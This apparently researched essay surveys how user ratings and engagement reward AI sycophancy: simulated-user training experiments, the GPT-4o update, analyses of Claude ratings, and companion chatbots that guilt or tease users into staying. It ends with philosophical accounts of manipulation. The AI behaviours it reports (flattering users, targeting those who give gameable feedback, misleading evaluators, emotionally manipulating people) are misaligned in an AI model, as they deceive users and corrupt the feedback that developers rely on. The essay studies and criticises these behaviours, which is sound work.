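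The researchers designed some of the feedback to be harmful. They told the simulated users what to like, and in the advice setting they made risky choices turn out well. The thumbs were also less noisy than real ones. Because language models are bad at imitating people who rarely press a button, the researchers labelled the conversations with the most extreme average ratings. Real users rate few replies and sometimes give a thumbs-up just to say goodbye, so the pattern would probably be harder to learn from their feedback. But real assistants have far more users. ChatGPT had 500 million a week in April 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and 2% of that is 10 million people.

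Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give gameable feedback. That seems a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how large that minority is, or whether real assistants have cues that identify these users as clearly as the simulated profiles did.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. The evaluators, who were paid, had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a computer program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more correct. On questions about passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47%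 to 70% with another.

Those figures no longer provide much support. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll, who also co-led the work with simulated users, had himself relied on the result. Chandna and colleagues dispute this particular demonstration but still accept that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

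### When the assistant can't see who wants validation

In the therapy experiments, the assistant could tell which users to target from their profiles or later messages. Assistants often have much less information about the user. Someone who writes "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" may want an honest opinion or reassurance that they did nothing wrong, and could word the question the same way in either case.

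Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what training does when this wish is hidden. They used an existing system for training empathetic assistants, which bases the reward on how a simulated user feels at the end of the conversation. In the system's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to be told they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with this share set at different levels from 0 to 50%, and kept everything else the same.

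They then tested the assistants on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Reddit's users had judged the poster at fault in half of them. Two AI judges recorded how often each assistant endorsed the poster, meaning it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. On replies where two human annotators agreed, the AI judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

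The starting model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training with no validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training population, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by an average of 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. Individual runs varied a lot, and one with 50% validation-seekers changed less than one with 24.6%.

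Asking for honesty gave users no measurable protection from the effects of other users' wish for validation. The researchers added a line to the posts asking the assistant to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

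### A lower bar, with judgement intact

An assistant might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it has become more likely to endorse any poster. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise.

The theory treats each post as producing some strength of evidence that the poster is innocent. Posts by innocent people tend to produce more of it than posts by guilty ones, but the two groups overlap. The assistant endorses a poster when the evidence passes a bar, called the *criterion*. *Discrimination* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Let H be the share of innocent posters that the assistant endorses and F the share of at-fault ones, and let z convert each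 share into a position on a bell curve. Then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The starting model endorsed 61% of innocent posters and 34% of at-fault posters. Since z(0.61) is about 0.28 and z(0.34) is about −0.41, its discrimination (d′) is 0.69 and its criterion (c) is 0.07. According to the same judge, raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered the criterion by 0.46 and raised discrimination by 0.12. If the starting model changed by those amounts, it would endorse about 79% of innocent posters and 50% of at-fault posters. It would distinguish the two groups slightly better than before, but it would also endorse more people who were in the wrong.

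The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Assistants that had moved equally far from the starting model still differed depending on how many validation-seekers they had trained with. The effect shrank somewhat but remained when the researchers replaced the emotional score with an AI judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge couldn't see users' hidden preferences, but it could see their reactions, so those preferences probably still affected the reward.

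The experiment has the same limits as other work with simulated users. Nearly all of it used one family of assistants and one simulator, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly the simulated validation-seekers reward validation. Endorsement also rose in a smaller test with a Llama model, but it rose a little in one Llama run with no validation-seekers too. Five of the six usable empathetic models released by other groups endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more than the models they were trained from did. Those models differ in many ways besides their training users, and only one of the two the researchers had singled out in advance clearly showed the effect.

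### Why visible traits lead to targeting

Zhang and colleagues also ran the training with each user's goal stated, and the result was very different. The assistant endorsed at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but it endorsed at-fault people with other goals less often than the starting model had. Stating the previously hidden goals therefore produced the same targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

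The mean-reward condition explains the difference, because it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose validation-seekers rate validation 3 points higher than candour, and everyone else rates it half a point lower. If the assistant can tell from the prompt which kind of user is writing, training makes it validate the validation-seekers, however few they are, and become more candid with everyone else.

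If the prompt reveals nothing, every user has the same gap, which is the average over both groups. With a share *s* of validation-seekers, it is

3 · s − 0.5 · (1 − s)

The gap is positive when *s* exceeds 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. At 2% it is −0.43, so training would make the assistant more candid with everyone, including validation-seekers. At 25% it is +0.38, so the assistant would validate everyone more. A small minority of users can therefore strongly affect how the assistant treats them if it can recognise them, but otherwise they have almost no effect.

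In the experiment with hidden goals, validation-seekers made the assistant endorse users more even when they were just 12% of users. Endorsement of users who wanted help to reflect or analyse rose from 71% to 92% during training. Other users apparently did little to counteract the effect, partly because the assistant seldom challenged people during training, so candid replies had few chances to score better.

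Real assistants probably fall between the two cases, because stored memories and long conversations give them imperfect clues about what a user wants. When Williams and colleagues tested an intermediate case by giving both groups identical openings, the harm was concentrated on gameable users but reached some of the others. It is also unclear how meaningful a clue has to be for an assistant to learn to target users with it. Favourite colour was enough in that work, but when Zhang and colleagues marked users with an arbitrary tag, the assistant didn't learn to target them. They tried this only once, and the run was unusual in other ways.

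When an assistant targets recognisable users, the ratings that trained it to do so come mostly from those users' conversations, so a developer knows roughly where to look for ratings to discount. If the wish for validation is hidden, the developer has no such guide, and a few people's ratings change the answers given to others whose own ratings were sound.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. By OpenAI's description, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and could see by 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

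In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI described the role of thumbs ratings more specifically. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

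The mean-reward condition shows how a useful signal can become harmful in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores misplaced agreement 0.5 lower than correction, while thumbs ratings score it 1.0 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.3, agreement earns 0.2 less than correction overall (−0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2), and training reduces it. If other changes halve the primary signal's influence, agreement earns 0.05 more (−0.25 + 0.3 = +0.05) and begins to rise, even though the thumbs ratings and their weight are the same. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights or said what the primary signal measured.

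Approval also affected the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so a trial that relies on their approval is a poor check on the training.

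The episode looks more like a general rise in sycophancy than targeting of particular users, because so many people noticed the change within days. But neither of OpenAI's accounts compares how the model treated different kinds of user, so targeting may also have happened. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a version of the update trained without thumbs ratings, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

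## What do real users' ratings and habits of use reward?

Outsiders can't see the thumbs ratings behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but a team led from Anthropic has analysed users' ratings of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-ups.

The researchers wanted to know whether users mark down conversations that could lead them astray. They had a language model look for three risks:

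- Claude might distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming that their colleagues were spying on them.
- Claude might distort someone's value judgements, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" to a user who had left the verdict to Claude.
- Claude might distort someone's actions, for example by scripting a break-up message that the user sent word for word.

Users pressed thumbs-up more often than average when any of these risks was moderate or severe, and this held across subject areas. The users weren't necessarily wrong, because the researchers measured only the *potential* for distortion. Someone who can't find the words to end a relationship, for example, may be well served by a message that Claude wrote.

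Timing may also explain part of the difference. Thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. If all the risky conversations had taken place from June 2025 onwards, we would expect about 83% of them to get a thumbs-up even if users didn't care about the risk. That is three points above the overall average used for comparison.

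### When the harm had already happened

A much smaller set of conversations contained signs that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them by cancelling subscriptions, confronting people or ending relationships. Most of them still held those beliefs, and they gave thumbs-ups more often than average. Users gave thumbs-ups much less often than average when Claude had distorted their value judgements or actions. People who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

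The simplest explanation is that people give low ratings when they notice harm. Someone who regrets a text message knows something went wrong. But if Claude has convinced someone that the police are following him, he thinks he has learned something important, and his thumbs-up is sincere. He is in the same position as the bakery owner whose doubts about the rent disappeared when he read the praise.

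But the method partly produces this contrast. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by looking for regret, and people who regret following advice will rate it badly. Users who followed bad advice and never realised it would not appear in this group. So the low ratings show that users rate down advice they regret, which is weaker evidence than showing that they rate down advice that harms them. The result for value judgements probably also rests on few cases, since the researchers found no distorted value judgements in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

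The worst cases were also rare in that sample. Claude had a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and 0.048% contained signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief. Even if users rated every such conversation highly, those ratings would be a tiny share of the total. They could still matter if an assistant learned to recognise the people who give them, as happened in the experiments with simulated users.

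### Does a reward model pick up the same taste?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that might draw a bad answer, such as a request to confirm a conspiracy theory or make a personal decision for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model labelled the answers that encouraged the distortion. The reward model then chose the best answer from larger and larger groups of candidates. If it favoured distorting answers, their share of its choices should have risen as the groups grew.

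The share barely changed in either direction. So this reward model didn't simply reproduce the preference that seemed to appear in users' thumbs ratings, perhaps because its training also emphasised honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't give much protection either. The average change could also be near zero because the reward model favours distortion in some conversations and opposes it in others.

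Some of the reward model's supposed errors are debatable. In one example, a tired user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks Claude to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.84 to an answer that told the user to stop and eat, and −0.14 to one that recommended the same thing but handed the decision back at the end. The researchers' labelling model counted the higher-scoring answer as distorting the user's actions, but many people in that situation would prefer it. The researchers acknowledged that the labels were noisy, and that some depended only on whether Claude had added a phrase such as "you know best".

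### What flattering advice does to the person rating it

Ratings of past conversations can't show how the same person would have reacted to a different answer, but experiments can. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which even one exchange with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

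A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, with the same title, describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the narrator, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

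People who got the sycophantic answer felt more in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the reading experiment and 1.0 in the live one. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the answer's quality 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They didn't seem to notice the flattery, since participants were about equally likely to call the sycophantic and the critical model objective.

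In the live experiment, people felt 25% more in the right but rated the answer only 9% higher. Other qualities of an answer can easily outweigh a difference of 9%, but training can amplify a small advantage if it is consistent.

The live experiment probably also exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to good advice. It compared flattery with a model told to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy that conversation, especially if they had done nothing wrong, and some participants may have done nothing wrong because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. A tactful adviser who took both sides seriously might have earned much better ratings. The reading experiment made a fairer comparison, since its critical answer followed the human consensus in a similar style, but its participants had no real relationship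 at stake. Both experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

Still, in the experiments, the same answers that changed people's view of a dispute also got higher ratings from them. This doesn't prove that the changed view caused the higher ratings, since people may just have enjoyed the support.

### A weak preference overall, and a strong one in places

If flattery earns better ratings, the datasets that developers use to train reward models should contain a preference for it. The three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* contain a slight one. The researchers, who work at Meta, took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset, kept those in which the user made a claim, and had a language model score how far each answer validated it. They calculated a margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating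 minus the share in which it was less validating.

| Dataset | Who chose the answer | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

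Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those win rates give it leads of about 0.36 and 0.10, compared with 1.10 for praise in the bakery example.

Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. When people made accurate factual claims, the margins in favor of agreement were +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. A developer would have no reason to discount a rating because the assistant agreed that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But the researchers also point out that a reward model trained on ratings that favor agreement mostly when the user is right may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

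When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the language model labelled invalid, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters thus strongly favoured answers that supported these claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that did not. For disputed claims about the nature of AI, the margins were +12.1, +11.1 and −3.2, respectively.

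The contrast between datasets deserves more weight than the exact figures. The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons, but a category barely above that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. With that margin, the true value behind −2.3 could easily be a small preference for validation, while the true value behind +23.4 would be unlikely to be zero.

Whether people became more careful when more was at stake varied by dataset. In HH-RLHF they did, and the overall margin fell from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high. In Chatbot Arena the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero.

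### Why the findings differ

The Meta researchers suggest the answer depends on who is choosing and what they think they are being asked. A Chatbot Arena voter can pick the response they like. A Community Alignment annotator is taking part in a project about people's values, and may think harder about what a good response should do. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were somewhere in between, because they had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves.

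This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worse when the rater wrote the prompt, but it isn't a proper test because the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models. If the model that writes better is also more validating, voters will appear to prefer validation even if they are choosing the better writing. A cleaner test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers.

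The studies also measure different things. The conversations Sharma and colleagues count as risky include those in which Claude tells someone what to do, even if it disagrees with them. Cheng and colleagues study whether an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel, while the Meta researchers study whether an answer endorses a claim. An answer that orders a user to apologise could therefore count as risky in the Claude study and as the opposite of sycophantic in the other two.

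Finally, users could strongly prefer support in personal disputes but only weakly prefer agreement overall, because most conversations aren't about disputes. Cheng and colleagues studied only disputes, and Chatbot Arena also shows its largest margin on moral claims.

If most of the agreeable answers that users rate are right to agree, it would be a mistake to give less weight to all of those ratings. There is more reason to distrust people's ratings of advice about their own conflicts. But even there, the distrust is based on the type of conversation and the rater's role, which don't show which ratings are wrong.

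### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

Thumbs ratings and comparisons record a single moment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied effects over weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one assistant and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal activity. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend might, which the researchers call "relationship-seeking" behaviour.

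After each conversation, people rated the assistant from 0 to 100. On average, they found the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more.

Ratings therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded. Meta asked annotators to choose the more engaging reply for its AI characters, which favours warmth. They might have had no preference for warmth if they had been asked which assistant was more helpful. A developer who collects ratings from first conversations will also overestimate how much people will enjoy the same warmth a month later.

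Other measures moved in the opposite direction. People who talked to the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when the weekly conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also almost 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Everyone's sense that the assistant understood them declined, and faster with the warm versions.

The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. About 23% of participants showed it. Some would show it by chance, since people's feelings go up and down, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When emotional conversations with a warm version were compared with political conversations with a cold one, there was one extra person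 for every 11.

A month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Warmth improved their mood by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a gap too small for most people to notice.

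These results complicate OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Most of the reward for excessive warmth disappears if a developer measures satisfaction by asking people after a month how much they like the assistant, but the reward might grow if the developer measures whether they come back. Kirk and colleagues can't determine how much, because they scheduled the conversations and so couldn't observe who would have returned by choice. Their evidence of wanting comes mainly from people's reports of their feelings and intentions. At the end, people could choose to say goodbye to the assistant, though it took extra time, and 44% did. But on average, they weren't significantly more likely to do so after using a warm version.

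Even when users follow an assistant's advice, rather than just return for another chat, they may not benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. But the people who had discussed a problem were no better off in general well-being than the control group.

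The trial shows that a developer can't take people's readiness to act on advice as evidence that it improved their lives. The advice may still have been useful, since someone can sort out a dispute with a landlord without becoming measurably happier, and 20 minutes is a short intervention. The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't compare AI advice with no AI. And 59.5% of the control group reported following advice, which suggests that people interpreted "following advice" loosely.

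There is also evidence that talking to chatbots does some good. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that short conversations made people feel better at the time, consistent with the brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues found. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, in which students' loneliness and sense of belonging improved very slightly relative to a comparison group. People may therefore return to an assistant because it helps them, but their return would look the same in the data if they were merely attached to it.

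### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Companion apps show engagement without enjoyment more clearly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, never did.

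The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of the tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these endings, or a blunter plain farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

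| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
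| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other tactics. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. When the chatbot told one person it couldn't let them go, the person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

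Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. By this measure, a user who replies by calling the chatbot a weirdo counts as a success, as does one who is enjoying the conversation. This is a much more basic fault than a preference for flattery, since a flattered user at least likes the answer.

The experiments show that training on continued conversation would reward these tactics, but the audit doesn't show that training on engagement produced them. An app's developer might have written them into its instructions, or a character's creator might have designed it to cling to users.

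Measuring return visits instead would probably discourage the crudest tactics, because people who read the pleading or the threat were much more likely to want to stop using the app. But hinting that there was one more thing to say, which kept people longest, made them no more likely to want to stop, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a plain farewell.

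## How do philosophers separate manipulation from legitimate influence?

The companion apps' hint that they had one more thing to say was manipulative, but that is easier to recognise than to explain. The chatbots made no threats, and users were free to leave.

Philosophers began writing about everyday manipulation in earnest only fairly recently, and they have already proposed at least half a dozen accounts of it. Robert Noggle, who developed two of them, begins his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation (revised March 2026) with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but some work by misleading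 Tonya and others by wearing her down. A good definition has to explain what they share without also covering honest advice or a moving story.

### Identifying manipulation and condemning it

Noggle distinguishes the *identification question* (what counts as manipulation?) from the *evaluation question* (when and why is manipulation wrong?). An answer to one limits the answers to the other. If manipulation is defined as all influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then all non-coercive influence other than rational persuasion is wrong, which almost no one believes.

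Most philosophers look for some fact about manipulative influence that people can recognise before deciding whether the influence was wrong. This avoids Allen Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder means wrongful killing. He argues that such a definition makes the word useless in moral argument. If "manipulative" just means "wrongful", telling Irving that his guilt trip was wrong because it was manipulative gives him no reason to agree.

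Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation on examples. The definition fails if it misses a clear case of manipulation or includes a clearly innocent one. This test depends on people agreeing about which cases are clear, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions philosophers rely on may be peculiar to rich Western societies.

### Is manipulation hidden influence?

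*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants a partner to clean the house pretends that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner makes a sensible decision based on a false belief. A manipulator can also exploit a bias without lying, for example by mentioning a high price first so that the next one seems low.

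This account explains why people who discover the truth feel "played". Everyone is constantly under many kinds of influence, and this is mostly harmless because people can allow for it. Tonya can treat Irving's enthusiasm with suspicion if she knows he wants her to change her plans, but not if she is unaware that he is influencing her.

The usual counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden are nagging and guilt trips. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times is hiding nothing, and the nagging would work less well if the parents didn't notice it. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate others openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. On their view, someone who repeatedly tries to make others feel guilty can be called manipulative, but succeeds in manipulating them only when they don't realise what is happening.

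This works for some guilt trips, but Anne Barnhill has pointed out that people can know a relative is trying to make them feel guilty, feel guilty anyway and give in. It is odd to call that a failed attempt when the relative got what they wanted. And the teenager never tried to hide anything.

Other philosophers apply the secrecy requirement to the manipulator's intention instead of the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project false intentions, as Iago does in Shakespeare's *Othello* when he poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators can plausibly deny what they intend. Neither change accounts for the teenager, who is open about wanting a phone.

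Jongepier and Klenk describe another possible defence of the view that manipulation is hidden by definition: classifying open guilt trips and pressure as coercion. That seems too strong for most cases, because coercion leaves people no acceptable alternative, and refusing to buy a phone is usually acceptable, even if resisting the pressure is tiring. Jongepier and Klenk also note that people complain about obviously manipulative adverts. If manipulation had to be hidden, these people would be misusing the word.

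Manipulation is therefore often hidden, and this is a good explanation of why much of it works. But defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes several cases that most people would consider among the clearest examples.

### Does manipulation bypass reason or make it worse?

A more traditional idea is that manipulation interferes with reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that, unlike coercion, it leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The clearest case would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it.

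Influence that literally bypasses reason is rare, though. Subliminal advertising and hypnosis probably don't work nearly as well as films suggest, and none of Irving's tactics takes away Tonya's ability to think. So defenders of this idea might instead define manipulation as any influence that works by something other than reasons.

But that covers too much, since it includes influences that few people would call manipulation. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may tell smokers nothing new and still put them off cigarettes. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being bullied appeals to feeling more than to fact. A job applicant who wears a suit to an interview creates a good impression, although the suit is poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like.

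One reply is that emotions can be part of good reasoning. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens a smoker may help the smoker think clearly. This reply is plausible, but it means that only some emotional appeals are manipulative, and we can no longer identify them by asking whether they bypass reason.

Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists in deliberately using nonrational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse. Making Tonya panic about a trivial risk fits this description, but the lung picture doesn't, because it helps people give a real danger its proper weight.

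Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate each other without damaging anyone's reasoning. He gives a counterexample to each of several versions of the opposite view. In one, a doctor has already decided not to give a very ill ninety-year-old woman an expensive treatment that she wants. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% don't, and she decides that it is too risky. The doctor has used a weakness she already had, without creating any fear or compulsion that stops her thinking, so manipulation doesn't always involve actively disrupting someone's mind.

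A defender can reply that the doctor still kept her from reasoning properly, even if he didn't create the weakness. Gorin's most important example is meant to rule out this reply. Suppose I plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months. I spend those months winning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and facts that you can easily check. Then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks that I was manipulating you all along, even though everything I told you was true and you had good reason to trust me. Manipulators use whichever reasons work best, and sometimes those are good reasons.

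If you later read about the plan in my journal, you would probably feel that I had been manipulating you for two months. That is some evidence for Gorin's verdict, and against the objection that I was only preparing to manipulate you, just as buying a crowbar is only preparation for a burglary. Gorin's other example is weaker. A politician who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for popular policies, wins the election and then pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. She may have given good arguments, but critics can say that she misled the voters in the ordinary way, because she kept her main purpose out of the centre of her campaign.

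In later work, Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's rationality. Massimo Renzo also thinks manipulators need their targets to reason. On his view, a manipulator exploits someone's efforts to respond to reasons so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This describes Iago well, because his plan depends on Othello doing a great deal of thinking. It fits the two months of honest advice less well, since the listener's trust rests on good evidence.

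All these accounts also have to explain which reasons matter. In another of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes that life would be worthless without God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and he does. Jacques reasoned well, given what he already believed. To say that James damaged his reasoning, we have to judge it by the reasons Jacques really had rather than the ones he accepted, and someone has to know what those reasons are. A standard based on people's own beliefs and values is easier to apply, but it can't explain what went wrong here.

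### Trickery beyond false belief

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the controls of a machine. The controls are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting:

- People should hold true beliefs and attend to the ones relevant to the decision.
- Their strongest desire should be for what they believe they have most reason to do.
- Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

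Manipulating someone means trying to move these settings away from the ideal. Lying does this to belief, as does distracting someone with true but irrelevant facts. For desire, Noggle gives the example of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door. Eventually he was lecturing from the hallway. Nobody had convinced him that the hallway was a good place to lecture, but he wanted to go there anyway.

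Noggle's example of sulking shows how broad the account is. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. He is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference seem more important than it should be on her turn. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so he hasn't given her a false belief.

The account also handles the emotional appeals that are a problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. If you describe starving children vividly because you think I'm paying too little attention to them, you are trying to move my emotions towards what you consider the right setting. If I remind my partner that she may lose her job, just to make her too anxious to argue about whose parents to visit, I'm using a similar method to move her emotions away from what I consider the right setting.

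Claudia Mills proposed a narrower version in 1995, in which manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle replies that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Skinner's students, for example, offered none. Anne Barnhill keeps the broader list of beliefs, desires and emotions but adds that the resulting faults must typically go against the target's interests, or probably do so in the circumstances.

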